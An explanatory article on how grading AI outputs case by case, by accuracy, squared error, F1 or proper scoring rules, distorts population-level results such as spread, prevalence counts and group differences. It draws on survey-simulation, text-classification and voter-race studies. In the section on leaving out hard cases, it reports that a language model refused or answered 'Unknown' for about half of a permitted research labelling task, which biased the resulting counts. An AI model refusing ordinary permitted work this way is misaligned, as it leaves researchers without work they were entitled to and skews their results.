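# How training AI for accuracy on individual cases distorts its behavior across a population

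## What a score for each case rewards, and what it leaves out

Developers usually train and compare AI systems by grading their outputs one case at a time. An image classifier earns a point for each picture it labels correctly. A weather model takes a penalty at each point of its map grid, and the penalty grows with the gap between forecast and observation. Averaging over all the cases gives a single number, and the system with the better number ranks higher. A *per-instance score* is any score of this kind: it grades each case separately and then takes the average. If x₁ to xₙ are the outputs, y₁ to yₙ the true outcomes and S the grading function, the score is

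(1/n) × [S(x₁, y₁) + … + S(xₙ, yₙ)].

The practice is old and extends well beyond AI. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) counted 63 papers in the 2008 volume of one meteorology journal that summarized forecasts by such an average. Of these, 58 used the squared error.

But many uses of AI depend on the outputs taken together. Someone who runs a classifier over a million hospital records may only want to know what share of the patients have a disease. A researcher who uses a language model (a system that learns from text to predict and produce more text) in place of survey respondents wants to know how opinion splits and how much groups differ. *Population-level behavior* means the shares, spread, group differences and correlations in a whole set of outputs. A system can do very well on a per-instance score and still get these properties badly wrong. Elementary probability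 is enough to show why, and often to predict the direction of the error.

### Seven yes, three no

Suppose a model is given only a short profile of each person, such as age, sex, education and region. Of a thousand people who share one profile, 700 answer yes to some question and 300 answer no. The model has to give an answer for each person, but the profile is the same for both groups.

If 70% of a group answers yes to a question and a model predicts yes for each person with the same probability q, its expected accuracy is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q. This increases with q, so accuracy is highest at q = 1. A model that always says yes is right 70% of the time. A model that says yes 70% of the time matches the group's split, but it is right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. The first model is 12 percentage points more accurate, but its predictions leave out the 30% of people who answer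 no.

More training data would not change this. A model that has learned the 70% figure perfectly still scores highest by answering yes every time. Even with 51% yes and 49% no, answering yes every time is the most accurate strategy, though it beats random matching by only about one percentage point. A more informative profile would help, because the conflict is exactly as large as the uncertainty the input leaves. If one further fact separated the 700 from the 300, the most accurate answers would also be the representative ones.

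Real survey data show the same pattern. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) tested how well language models predict 10,000 individual answers from twelve countries in the World Values Survey. Predicting the most common overall answer to each question for every respondent scores 52.6%, level with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Predicting the most common answer in each respondent's country scores 63.2%, though this figure is slightly inflated because the same answers were used to find the most common one and to grade the predictions. Ranking by accuracy would put this method above every model tested, even though it removes all disagreement within each country. The most accurate model scored 57.9% and kept half of the spread in human answers.

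### Squared error and the missing spread

Now code yes as 1 and no as 0, and let the model output any number x. The expected squared error is

0.7(1 − x)² + 0.3x² = (x − 0.7)² + 0.21.

The minimum is at x = 0.7, the mean of the answers. The remaining error of 0.21 is their variance, which no choice of x can remove. So squared error rewards predicting the average, while accuracy rewards predicting the most common answer. All thousand people receive the output 0.7, which matches the group's mean but erases the differences between them.

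Drawing a 1 or a 0 at random in the proportions 70 to 30 would restore the variety, but the draw would be wrong 42% of the time, so its expected squared error would be 0.42, exactly twice the minimum. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017), a paper on image restoration, proves the general result that drawing the output from the true distribution of originals given the input preserves the overall distribution and has exactly twice the smallest achievable squared error.

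How much spread goes missing when profiles differ? The law of total variance gives the answer. Write Y for the outcome and X for the input:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | X)] + Var(E[Y | X]).

The total variance of the outcomes is the average variance within profiles plus the variance of the profile means. The best output under squared error is the profile mean, E[Y | X], so the outputs vary only as much as the profile means do. They therefore vary less than the outcomes whenever the input doesn't fully determine the outcome.

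If a population splits evenly between two profiles, and 70% of one and 30% of the other answer yes, then half of everyone answers yes and the variance of the answers is 0.25. The variance within each profile is 0.21, and the remaining 0.04 comes from the difference between the profile means, which each lie 0.2 from the overall mean. The outputs of a system that gives each profile's mean therefore have a standard deviation of 0.2, compared with 0.5 for the real answers. The *dispersion ratio*, the standard deviation of a system's outputs divided by that of the real population, is 0.4, where 1 would be correct. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) derives the same kind of shrinkage for weather fields.

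We can compare the three strategies using two profiles. In the real population, the share of yes answers differs by 40 percentage points between the profiles. All three strategies produce the correct overall share of yes answers, which is one half.

| Output for each person | Accuracy | Mean squared error | Gap between profiles | Dispersion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The profile's most common answer | 70% | 0.30 | 100 points | 1.0 |
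| The profile's average | not applicable | 0.21 | 40 points | 0.4 |
| A random draw from the profile's answers | 58% | 0.42 | 40 points | 1.0 |

The random draw is the only strategy that gets both the gap between groups and the spread within them right, yet it has the worst figure in both per-instance columns. Choosing the most common answer exaggerates the gap, turning a difference of 40 points between two groups into a difference of 100. Using the average keeps the gap correct but removes all variation within each group.

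Checking only the totals would also miss a problem in the top row. Because the two profiles mirror each other, the overall share and the overall spread are both correct, even though every minority answer within each profile has disappeared. The row matches the overall distribution with an error of 0.30, lower than the random draw's 0.42. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) makes the more general point that sampling from the conditional distribution is often not the way to match the overall distribution with the lowest error. A test of population-level behavior has to check within groups as well as across them.

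A real system's predictions may not be the ones that maximize any score. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) had three language models use six background variables to predict 340 Americans' views on vaccine safety and their confidence in federal oversight of vaccines. They also fitted an ordered logit, a standard statistical model for ranked answers, to the same variables. The logit's predictions had 71% of the observed variance on one attitude and 83% on the other, so some of the compression comes from having limited information about people. GPT-5.4-mini's predictions had only about a quarter of the observed variance on both attitudes (a dispersion ratio near 0.5), which limited information does not explain. Claude Sonnet 4.6's predictions had 1.64 times the observed variance on vaccine safety. On confidence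 in federal oversight, more formal prompts raised Claude's agreement with individuals but moved its distribution of answers further from the real one.

### Which property a score elicits

In Gneiting's terms, a score is *strictly consistent* for some property of a distribution, such as its mean, if reporting that property is the only way to get the best expected score. A property is *elicitable* if at least one such score exists. Squared error elicits the mean, and absolute error elicits the median. In the 70/30 example, the expected absolute error is 0.7(1 − x) + 0.3x = 0.7 − 0.4x, which is lowest at x = 1, so absolute error rewards exaggeration where squared error rewards shrinkage.

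When a score rewards one property of a distribution and forecasters report another, the score can even rank the wrong forecaster first. Gneiting simulated a volatile daily asset price and three forecasters. A "statistician" knew how the process worked and always reported the true mean, an "optimist" always said 5, and a "pessimist" always said 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician had the lowest squared error, with 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist had the lowest absolute error, with 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97. The statistician lost because she reported the mean, while absolute error rewards the median. The price distribution is so skewed that its median is less than half its mean. Reporting the median instead lowers her absolute error to 0.86. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026)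 finds the same thing in another synthetic experiment, where pairing absolute error with median forecasts restores the correct ranking.

No score for a single reported number can have the variance, a measure of spread, as its unique best answer. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) lists the variance among the properties that are not elicitable in this sense. According to a result that Gneiting credits to Kent Osband, if two distributions share the value of an elicitable property, any mixture of them must share it too. A group that unanimously says yes has variance 0, as does a group that unanimously says no, but an equal mix of the two has variance 0.25. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2024) points out that the variance becomes elicitable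 only jointly with the mean, so the system has to report more than one number per case.

### Scores that reward the true probability

Now suppose that instead of committing to one output, the model states a probability p that a person with this profile answers yes. The *Brier score* is (p − y)², where y is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Its expected value in the example is (p − 0.7)² + 0.21, which is lowest at p = 0.7. The *logarithmic score* (log score) is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual answer. Its expected value is −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p), and setting the derivative to zero gives 0.7/p = 0.3/(1 − p), so p = 0.7 is again best. Both scores penalize overconfidence. Moving from 0.7 to 0.99 raises the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.29 and the expected log score from 0.61 to 1.39. At p = 1, the log score is infinite if even one person says no.

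Both are *proper scoring rules*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. They are *strictly* proper because no other report does equally well. Glenn Brier introduced his score in 1950, and Waghmare and Ziegel describe him as the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

If a forecaster answers with whichever option they gave the higher probability, and that option is correct 70% of the time, then stating 0.51, 0.7 or 0.99 earns the same 70% accuracy. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, therefore classify this zero-one score as proper but not strictly proper. Stating the true probability never lowers the expected score, but any other probability that favors the same option scores just as well.

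The linear score is worse. It equals the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The expected score in the example is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), the same rising line as before, so the forecaster does best by reporting certainty. Gneiting and Raftery show that this score is not proper. This matters because a model that draws its answers from its own probabilities and earns a point for each correct one is in effect working under the linear score. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, expect overconfidence from such a reward.

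The Brier score is squared error applied to probabilities. It rewards honest forecasts, but squared error can also produce a simulated population without spread, depending on how people use the prediction. If seven in ten people in a group say yes, the prediction that minimizes squared error is 0.7. Using that number as each person's simulated answer produces a group in which everyone said "0.7". Reading it as a probability loses nothing, because the mean of a yes/no outcome determines its whole distribution. The mean doesn't determine the whole distribution of rainfall or income, and squared error doesn't reward a system for learning more than the mean.

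Scoring cases one by one is therefore not the problem in itself. Waghmare and Ziegel give a theorem showing that when a strictly proper rule is applied to each case separately and the scores are averaged, the expected result is best only if the forecast for every profile equals the true distribution of outcomes for that profile. Those distributions, together with the mix of profiles, determine the overall shares, the spread and the group gaps. The theorem describes an ideal, whereas real models learn from finite data. Waghmare and Ziegel add that different proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently no matter how much data there is.

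Even a perfect forecast can lose information when its probabilities are converted into yes-or-no answers. Suppose the model correctly gives 0.7 for each of the thousand people. These probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that they agree with the observed frequencies, and they add up to 700 yes answers. A *decision rule* that turns every probability above 0.5 into a yes gives 1,000, an error caused by the threshold rather than the training score.

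Such a rule is often right for the individual case. Antunes and colleagues design a model that sends court documents to the competent office. They train it with the log and Brier scores, then have it follow the most probable option at each step unless that probability is too low to act on. A document has to go somewhere, so the most likely office is the sensible choice. But counting the routed documents could give a misleading estimate of each office's true share, and adding up the probabilities would give a better one.

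### Two towns and the rain

Honest probabilities for single cases can also leave out how the cases depend on each other. Suppose two towns each have a 50% chance of rain tomorrow. If they lie in the same valley, they may always get rain together. If a mountain range separates them, rain in one may have no bearing on rain in the other. The *marginal distribution*, the distribution of one quantity alone, is the same in both situations. The *joint distribution*, which describes both quantities together, including how they depend on each other, is different. The chance that both towns get rain is 50% in the valley and 25% with the mountains, while the chance that at least one does is 50% in the valley and 75% with the mountains. An emergency service with a single pump crew needs to know the chance that both towns get rain, which can't be worked out from the separate forecasts alone.

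Grading each town's forecast separately does not distinguish the two situations, because a 50% forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.25 in each town however strongly the towns' outcomes are related. Even with a strictly proper score and an honest forecaster, a system that wrongly treated the valley towns as independent would score no worse. The same problem arises with simulated people. A model can match the share of people who say yes to each of two survey questions and still be wrong about how many say yes to both.

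Some scores do measure dependence. Pic and colleagues discuss the *variogram score*, which compares the expected difference between two places with the difference that occurs. With rain coded as 1 and dry as 0, the difference between the valley towns is always 0. If a forecast treats them as independent, the expected difference is 0.5 on average, and the penalty for the pair is 0.25. The correct joint forecast has no penalty. However, adding the same constant error to both places leaves the variogram score unchanged. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) therefore combines a score for the marginal distributions with another for the copula, the part of a joint distribution that holds only the dependence.

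What a score rewards therefore depends on what counts as one case. If a case is both towns on one day, a strictly proper score for the joint forecast rewards getting the dependence between them right. The forecast must then give a probability for each of the four combinations of wet and dry, and for twenty towns there are more than a million combinations.

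## Counting with classifiers

The obvious way to find out what share of the articles in a news archive report a protest is to run a classifier over all of them and count the labels. Researchers call this method *classify and count*. They use it to estimate a category's *prevalence*, the share of the population that belongs to it.

In *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, Forman (2005) tested this method on 21 text classification tasks, varying the true share of positives from 5% to 95%. In one task, a classifier trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives scored nearly 90% on the F-measure, a standard score that balances missed positives against false ones. Its counts were still too high when positives were rare and too low when they were common, and more training data did not fix this. Classifiers trained for accuracy usually undercount rare categories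 because they favor the majority answer, which is "no" for a rare category.

In *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, Hopkins and King (2010) also warned social scientists that a method can classify a high percentage of documents correctly and still be "hugely biased" about the proportion in each category. They proposed estimating the proportions directly. In *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, Jerzak, King and Strezhnev (2022) add that the bias can grow even as the percentage of correct labels rises.

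### How an 8-point gap becomes 3.6

*Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which 14% of the sentences in party manifestos and 6% of those in news articles appeal to some value, such as security. A classifier finds half of the sentences that appeal to the value, so its *true positive rate* (also called recall) is 0.50. It also flags 5% of the sentences that don't, so its *false positive rate* is 0.05.

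In manifestos, the classifier correctly assigns 7% of all sentences to the category and another 4.3% by mistake, for a total of 11.3%. In news, it assigns 3% correctly and 4.7% by mistake, for a total of 7.7%. The average across the two groups is 9.5%, close to the true 10%, but the classifier's count shows a gap of only 3.6 percentage points between manifestos and news, when the true gap is 8.

The algebra is short. Write π for the true prevalence in a group, and tpr and fpr for the two rates. The expected count, as a share of the group, is

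tpr × π + fpr × (1 − π) = fpr + (tpr − fpr) × π.

If the rates are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's count from the other's cancels the first term and leaves the true gap multiplied by tpr − fpr, here 0.45 × 8 = 3.6 points. Statisticians call this shrinkage *attenuation*. Random error in a measured quantity usually leaves the difference between two group averages intact, because the error is unrelated to the true quantity. Errors in yes-or-no labels do depend on the truth, since a false positive can occur only where the value is absent and a miss only where it is present. The gap shrinks because the group with more of the value has more misses and fewer false positives.

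The formula also shows that a classifier with fixed error rates counts correctly at only one prevalence, fpr / (1 − tpr + fpr), which is about 9% in the example. It overcounts positives in groups with a lower prevalence and undercounts them in groups with a higher one.

Accuracy is a poor guide to how well a classifier estimates the overall rate or the gap between groups. With equal numbers of sentences from the two groups, the classifier in the example labels 90.5% of them correctly. If a stricter threshold lowers the true positive rate to 0.40 and the false positive rate to 0.02, accuracy rises to 92.2%, but the share of sentences labeled positive drops from 9.5% to 5.8%, and the measured gap between the groups shrinks further, to 3 points.

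### The threshold sets the total

Yeste and Rosso then examined a real classifier in the same way. Their test set has 14,569 sentences from news articles and party manifestos, written in nine languages and machine-translated into English where necessary. Experts marked which of 19 human values each sentence appeals to. The classifier averages the probabilities from three fine-tuned language models and performs about as well as the best entries in the English version of a 2024 competition on this data.

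That competition ranked entries by *macro-F1*, the F-measure (F1) averaged over the 19 values. The F1 of a single value is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct labels, FP the number of false labels and FN the number of missed labels.

With the default probability threshold of 0.5, the classifier found 39% fewer value mentions than the experts did. Competitors usually tune the threshold to maximize macro-F1. Doing so raised the score from 0.284 to 0.335, but the classifier then found 28% more mentions than the experts did.

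The overcount follows from the formula for F1, which has no term for sentences that the classifier correctly leaves unlabeled. Tuning for F1 therefore favors a low threshold when a value is rare. Yeste and Rosso cite a theorem that for a perfectly calibrated classifier, the best threshold is half the highest F1 it can reach, or about 0.17 here. Their tuned thresholds were somewhat higher, between 0.23 and 0.29, because the raw probabilities in that range were too high. Only 18% to 20% of the sentences with such probabilities carried the value, so the classifier was labeling borderline sentences that were about four times as likely to lack the value as to carry it.

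A *prevalence-matched* threshold avoids this. If annotators found a value in 3% of a labeled sample, the researcher sets the threshold so that the classifier also labels 3% of that sample. The classifier then misses as many labels as it wrongly adds, so the errors cancel in the count. With one such threshold per value, the total came within 1% of the experts' total. Macro-F1 was 0.336, practically the same as before, when the total was 28% too high, so the benchmark score did not reflect the improvement in the count.

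Forman had objected to balancing the two kinds of error in advance, because the balance depends on the prevalence, which may differ in new data. The study supports his objection. The overall total was right because the test sentences resembled the labeled sample. Reusing each value's share in that sample, without a classifier, did almost as well, with an average error of 0.27 points per value compared with 0.21 with the classifier. For single languages, whose prevalences differ from the average, the prevalence-matched totals were off by 16.5% on average and by as much as 45%.

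### Comparing groups, and four corrections

Yeste and Rosso compared manifestos with news on each of the 19 values. They also compared every pair of languages on each value, for a total of 684 language comparisons. They summarize each of the two sets of comparisons with a slope. A slope of 1 means that differences keep their size on average. At a slope of 0.6, a 10-point difference appears as 6 points on average.

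| Method | Value mentions found, relative to experts | Slope, manifestos against news | Slope, language pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count, default threshold | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Count, threshold tuned for macro-F1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| Count, prevalence-matched thresholds | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Average of calibrated probabilities | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Adjusted count, prevalence-matched thresholds | 1.04 | 2.56 | 1.60 |
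| Adjusted count, iterative variant | 0.98 | 3.90 | 2.02 |
| Slope correction | 1.01 | 1.05 | 0.90 |

Differences between languages shrank at every threshold. Prevalence-matched counts detected 49% of the 126 language differences that were statistically significant in the experts' labels. These counts kept the differences between manifestos and news at nearly their true size, but only because two errors canceled out.

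Labels from a language model did worse. Yeste and Rosso prompted Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, with labeled examples, and it overcounted value mentions by 61% or 86%, depending on the setup. In the expert labels, stimulation (the value of excitement and novelty) appears in 6.9% of manifesto sentences and 2.1% of news sentences. In one version of the Gemma labels, it was more common in news (4.9%) than in manifestos (1.7%).

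One remedy is to average the classifier's probabilities instead of applying a threshold. Forman called this idea "ill-conceived" because probabilities calibrated on one population stop being calibrated when the prevalence changes. In Yeste and Rosso's data, averaging calibrated probabilities gave exactly the right overall total, but it shrank differences between manifestos and news to about two thirds of their actual size, and differences between languages to little more than a third.

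Both results make sense because a classifier calibrated on the whole collection isn't necessarily calibrated within each group. Suppose the classifier gives a probability of 0.3 to a certain kind of sentence, and 30% of such sentences do carry the value. If nine in ten of them come from news and the rest from manifestos, the true figure could be 28% in news and 48% in manifestos. The classifier is given the sentence but not the genre, so it outputs 0.3 for both. The estimated total is right, but for these sentences the estimates show no difference between the genres.

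**Adjusted counts.** Forman's own first remedy was to run the formula for the expected count backward. Subtract the false positive rate from the count and divide by tpr − fpr:

π = (count − fpr) / (tpr − fpr).

In the example, (11.3 − 5) / 0.45 gives back 14%, and (7.7 − 5) / 0.45 gives back 6%. The researcher estimates the two rates from labeled data. In Forman's experiments, the method did poorly with only ten positive training examples but tracked the true share well with 200.

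The correction assumes that the classifier errs at the same rates in the new data as in the labeled data. More recent methods keep a version of this assumption. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025) presents a Bayesian method that adds uncertainty intervals to the estimated share. The method requires that the classifier's scores for actual positives follow the same distribution in both datasets, and likewise for actual negatives.

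Yeste and Rosso's classifier violated the assumption. For one value, concern for the welfare of others, it wrongly flagged 8.1% of the manifesto sentences that lacked the value but only 2.8% of the news sentences that lacked it. It also found 55% of the sentences that expressed the value in manifestos, but only 41% in news. The real difference between manifestos and news on this value was 10.2 points, but it came out as 30.4 points in the adjusted counts. Across all 19 values, different versions of the method inflated the differences between the two sources by a factor of 2.6 to 3.9.

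A change to the small example shows how this happens. If the true positive rate stays at 0.50 but the false positive rate is 8% in manifestos and 3% in news, the raw counts are 13.9% and 5.8%, almost exactly right. A researcher who pools equal numbers of sentences from the two groups will measure a single false positive rate of about 5.4%. Adjusting with that rate corrects for a shrinkage that the uneven errors had already offset, and produces 19% and 1%, a gap of 18 points where the true gap is 8.

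Measuring the rates separately in each group removes this bias on average, but it requires a lot of labeled text. With 951 to 2,326 labeled sentences per language, the adjusted differences between languages were still off by 3.4 points on average, compared with 1.3 for plain counts.

**Slope correction.** An option that takes less work is to measure the shrinkage on labeled data and divide by it. In the original example, this gives 3.6 / 0.45 = 8. In the language comparisons, the correction raised the slope from 0.58 to 0.90 and reduced the average error of the clear differences from 2.25 to 1.83 points. It also magnified the noise in small differences, so the average error over all comparisons rose from 1.29 to 1.54 points. The measured shrinkage also doesn't carry over to other kinds of comparison. Dividing the differences between manifestos and news by the slope for languages inflated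 them by about half.

**Prediction-powered inference**, which checks the classifier against labeled documents in each group, gave the most accurate estimates. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) sets out the steps for estimating a single share. The analyst runs the classifier on all N documents and averages its output. Experts then label a random sample of n documents, and the analyst computes the classifier's average error on that sample and subtracts it from the first average. In the manifesto example, the classifier's average output would be 11.3%, its average error on the labeled sample would be −2.7 points, and the corrected estimate would be 14%.

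Nothing here depends on the classifier being good. Its average error is the same in expectation in the random sample as in the full collection, so it cancels. A better classifier makes the estimate more precise. The variance of the estimate is roughly

Var(output) / N + Var(output − label) / n,

and since N is usually large, the second term matters most. It shrinks as the classifier's outputs come closer to the experts' labels.

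Yeste and Rosso applied this correction to averages of calibrated probabilities, with about 58 labeled documents per language. They detected 86% of the significant language differences, against 49% with prevalence-matched counts, and the average error fell from 1.29 to 0.94 points. Using the labeled documents without the classifier gave an error of 1.34 points. With about 22 labeled documents per language, the advantage over counts was smaller (60% against 51%), and with about six, the method did worse than counting.

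Any fault in the expert labels carries over into the corrected results. Halterman and Keith simulated a study of protests whose written definition did not settle whether violent events count. A related correction method gave biased results no matter how accurate the language model was, because the experts' labels were wrong for the study's question. Yeste and Rosso face a version of this problem, because a separate team labeled each language and the teams marked a value in anywhere from 30% to 86% of sentences. Some of the language differences that the correction restores may therefore be differences between teams.

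### When the classifier supplies the groups

In much social research, the attribute is known and a classifier must infer the groups, the reverse of the cases so far. A voter file may record each person's party but not their race, so researchers infer race from names and then compare party affiliation across the inferred groups.

Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, tested the use of classifiers to count people by race on 19,998 voters in North Carolina, where voters report their own race. They drew roughly equal numbers of White, Black and Hispanic voters and fewer from other groups. In this sample, 20.4% of White and 73.3% of Black voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 points. Ordinary labels, which assign each voter to the most likely group, understated the gap by 36% to 65% depending on the tool. Weighting voters by their probabilities of belonging to each group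 understated it more, by 58% to 81%.

Wrong labels put members of one group into another. One tool that relies on surnames alone labeled 82% of Black voters as White. Pipal and colleagues' table of its errors implies that about 39% of the voters it labeled White were White and about a third were Black.

Weighting is worse still, as a simplified case shows. Suppose half of all voters have surnames whose bearers are 80% Black and 20% White, and the other half have surnames with the reverse mix. Suppose also that 73% of Black voters and 20% of White voters are Democrats, whatever their surname. The first half contains 62.4% Democrats and the second half 30.6%. Labeling each half by its majority gives a gap of 31.8 points instead of the true 53. Weighting counts each voter as 80% of a member of one group and 20% of a member of the other, so both halves contribute to both groups' averages. The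 estimates are then 56% for Black voters and 37% for White voters, a gap of 19 points.

The correct answer can still be recovered. If b and w are the rates for Black and White voters, then 0.8b + 0.2w = 62.4 and 0.2b + 0.8w = 30.6, and the only solution is b = 73 and w = 20. BIRDiE, a statistical model that McCartan and colleagues published in 2025, applies the same logic to thousands of names, estimating race and party jointly. It starts from BISG (Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding), which derives race probabilities from census data on surnames and places of residence. Using county-level BISG probabilities, Pipal and colleagues estimated a gap of 54.1 points, while the true gap was 52.9. The estimate was off by 2.9 points with less detailed geography and by 2.0 points with more detailed geography.

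BIRDiE assumes that among people of the same race and area, the name is unrelated to the outcome. Pipal and colleagues found no sign of a violation, though their test could have missed one. The estimates also depend on the model's settings. BIRDiE understated the gap by 12 points when they used surname-only probabilities and let the party rates vary freely by county.

Better individual predictions did not produce better estimates of the gap. When Pipal and colleagues combined detailed BISG probabilities with answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy rose from 74.1% to 79.4%. BIRDiE's estimate went from 2.0 points too large to 5.4 points too small, although the difference in the size of the error was within sampling noise. Recalibrating the BISG probabilities on voters of known race, without any language model, improved both accuracy and the log score, a strictly proper scoring rule,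 but increased BIRDiE's error to 10.3 points.

Weighting by probabilities from pyethnicity, a neural network trained on voter files, estimated the Black share of the sample to within 0.3 points of the true 25%, but understated the registration gap by more than half. The calibrated averages in Yeste and Rosso's study also got the total almost exactly right but greatly understated the difference.

### Accuracy from leaving out the hard cases

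Language models add a further complication because they sometimes decline to answer. In the North Carolina sample, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct for 89.3% of the voters it labeled, the highest figure of any tool, but it labeled only about half of the sample. It refused to label some names and answered "Unknown" for others.

Pyethnicity was correct for 90.0% of the voters that Haiku labeled but only 66.6% of those it left out, so Haiku had mostly skipped the harder names. When Pipal and colleagues kept only the most confident half of pyethnicity's predictions, its accuracy rose to 94.1%. With missing labels counted as errors, Haiku's accuracy was 45.1%, the lowest in the comparison.

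The wording of the request shifted this balance. In a trial with 200 voters, presenting the task as academic research raised the share that Haiku labeled from 50% to 82% and lowered its accuracy on those it labeled from 80% to 61%. Haiku was similarly selective in a test on the gender of 10,000 Chinese names. It labeled only 8% of the names and agreed with the majority gender for 85.1% of those, compared with 70.4% for the names labeled by the commercial tool Genderize.io. On the 735 names that both tools labeled, both scored 85.4%.

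Skipping cases biases a count when the skipped people differ from the rest. Haiku left three quarters of Black voters unlabeled, and counting its labels gives a Black share of 9.7% instead of 25%. The omissions also depended on age. White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, but Haiku's labels implied a gap of 10.3 years. The Black voters it marked "Unknown" averaged 55 years old, compared with 50 for all Black voters. One possible reason is that distinctive first names are more common among younger people, though the study can't establish this.

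Pipal and colleagues knew every voter's true race, so they could split this 6-year error into a part due to selection and a part due to wrong labels. When they used true race but included only the voters Haiku had labeled, the age gap was still 4.4 years too large, which is the selection error. Wrong labels added the remaining 1.6 years. Weighting the labeled voters by race can't remove the selection error, because the voters Haiku didn't label differ in age from labeled voters of the same race.

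Filling in the missing labels with pyethnicity's reduced the error in the age gap to about a tenth of a year, but it increased the error in the party registration gap. Haiku's labels alone understated that gap by 19 points, and the combined labels by 26, because the added voters were the ones whose race was hardest to infer from their names.

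## Classifiers that exaggerate group differences

A classifier with the same error rates in every group shrinks the differences between groups, but many classifiers enlarge them. *Bias amplification* means that a link between a group and a label is stronger in a model's predictions than in its training data. The usual measure is a subtraction:

amplification = gap between groups in the predictions − gap between groups in the data.

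Within one group, the predicted share of a label exceeds the true share by the false positives minus the misses. Write FP and FN for these two errors, each as a share of the whole group, and let group 1 be the one where the label is more common. Then

amplification = (FP₁ − FN₁) − (FP₂ − FN₂).

A classifier can exaggerate a difference between groups only if its error rates differ between them, which easily happens when the input reveals the group and the model uses group membership as evidence.

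Suppose women make up 70% of the people in a set of kitchen photos and 30% in a set of workshop photos. In one photo out of five, the person is clearly visible, and a model labels their gender correctly. In the rest, the only evidence is the room, so the model gives the likelier gender a probability of 0.7. If it always outputs the likelier label, it labels 94% of the people in kitchens as women (the 14% who are clearly visible women plus the 80% who are unclear) and 6% of those in workshops. The gap between the two sets grows from 40 percentage points to 88. Men mislabeled as women in kitchens account for 24 of the added 48 points, and women mislabeled as men in workshops account for the other 24. Yet always choosing the likelier label is 76% accurate, while drawing labels at random from the same probabilities is only 66% accurate.

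### The cooking pictures

The best-known early measurement is in *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017). They trained a model to name the activity in a picture and who is performing it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the cooking pictures in the training data, but in only 16% of the model's predictions. Across 212 activities, the predicted share of the more common gender was on average 4.2 percentage points too high on test images. For a second model, which labeled objects and people's gender, the figure was 4.0 points. In a separate set of development images, the first model exaggerated the gender imbalance for fewer than half of the activities, and did so most for activities that were already lopsided.

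Zhao and colleagues put a *corpus-level constraint* on the trained models' predictions without changing the models themselves. For every activity, the share of men across all predictions had to stay within 5 percentage points of the share in the training data. Because this constraint depends on the predictions for all the images, their algorithm worked in up to 100 rounds. In each round, it labeled every image separately, checked the totals, and added a penalty to the labels that were over their limit before the next round.

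The constraint cut average amplification from 4.2 to 2.5 points for activities and from 4.0 to 2.1 for objects. Accuracy on activities fell from 24.14% to 24.01%, and the objects score fell by even less. But the share of men among the cooks rose only from 16% to 20%, and 102 of the 212 activities were still outside their limits, down from 149.

Those image models are long obsolete, but newer forms of the measure and the constraint are still in use. Researchers can now also separate three causes of amplification: the decision rule, too little data on the minority, and training that stops too early.

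### Choosing the likelier label

*Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) measures how much of the gap between groups comes from the decision rule. In its example, a company has hired 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants, and a model predicts hiring from gender alone. The model's probabilities are correct, but rounding them at a threshold of one half rejects every woman and accepts every man. Each person's final label equals their probability plus the change from rounding, so the 100-point gap splits into 2 points that were already in the outcomes and 98 from rounding. In the kitchen example, 40 points were already in the outcomes and 48 come from rounding.

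Rounding can also hide a difference. If the two rates were 55% and 95%, everyone would be above the threshold and would be accepted. Plecko and Bareinboim argue that regulators should treat the real difference in outcomes separately from the difference that a threshold adds. US discrimination law can permit a practice with unequal results when it serves a business need, but permission to use the real difference does not necessarily cover the added one.

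*Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2024) compared the race labels in a commercial file of American voters with the race that 6.4 million North Carolina voters had reported themselves. The vendor gives each voter the most probable label, and the file contained 28.2% fewer Black voters than the self-reports. Inaccurate probabilities accounted for 16.3 points of this shortfall, and choosing the most probable label accounted for the other 11.9. That choice also exaggerated differences between places, making mostly white counties look even whiter.

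Dong and colleagues then chose all the labels jointly, looking for the most accurate set whose shares match the model's average probabilities.

| Rule | Accuracy | Total error in the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable label | 84.4% | 0.150 |
| Random draw from the probabilities | 77.6% | 0.074 |
| Joint choice, matching statewide shares | 84.1% | 0.074 |
| Joint choice, matching each county's shares | 83.4% | 0.074 |

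The joint choice loses so little accuracy because it changes the labels whose probabilities are closest to even. Relabeling a voter whose probabilities are 51% and 49% lowers expected accuracy for that voter by only 2 points, whereas a random draw will sometimes overturn a label that was 90% certain. This advantage depends on having such nearly even cases. In the kitchen example, every unclear photo has the same probability, so matching the shares would lower accuracy as much as drawing at random.

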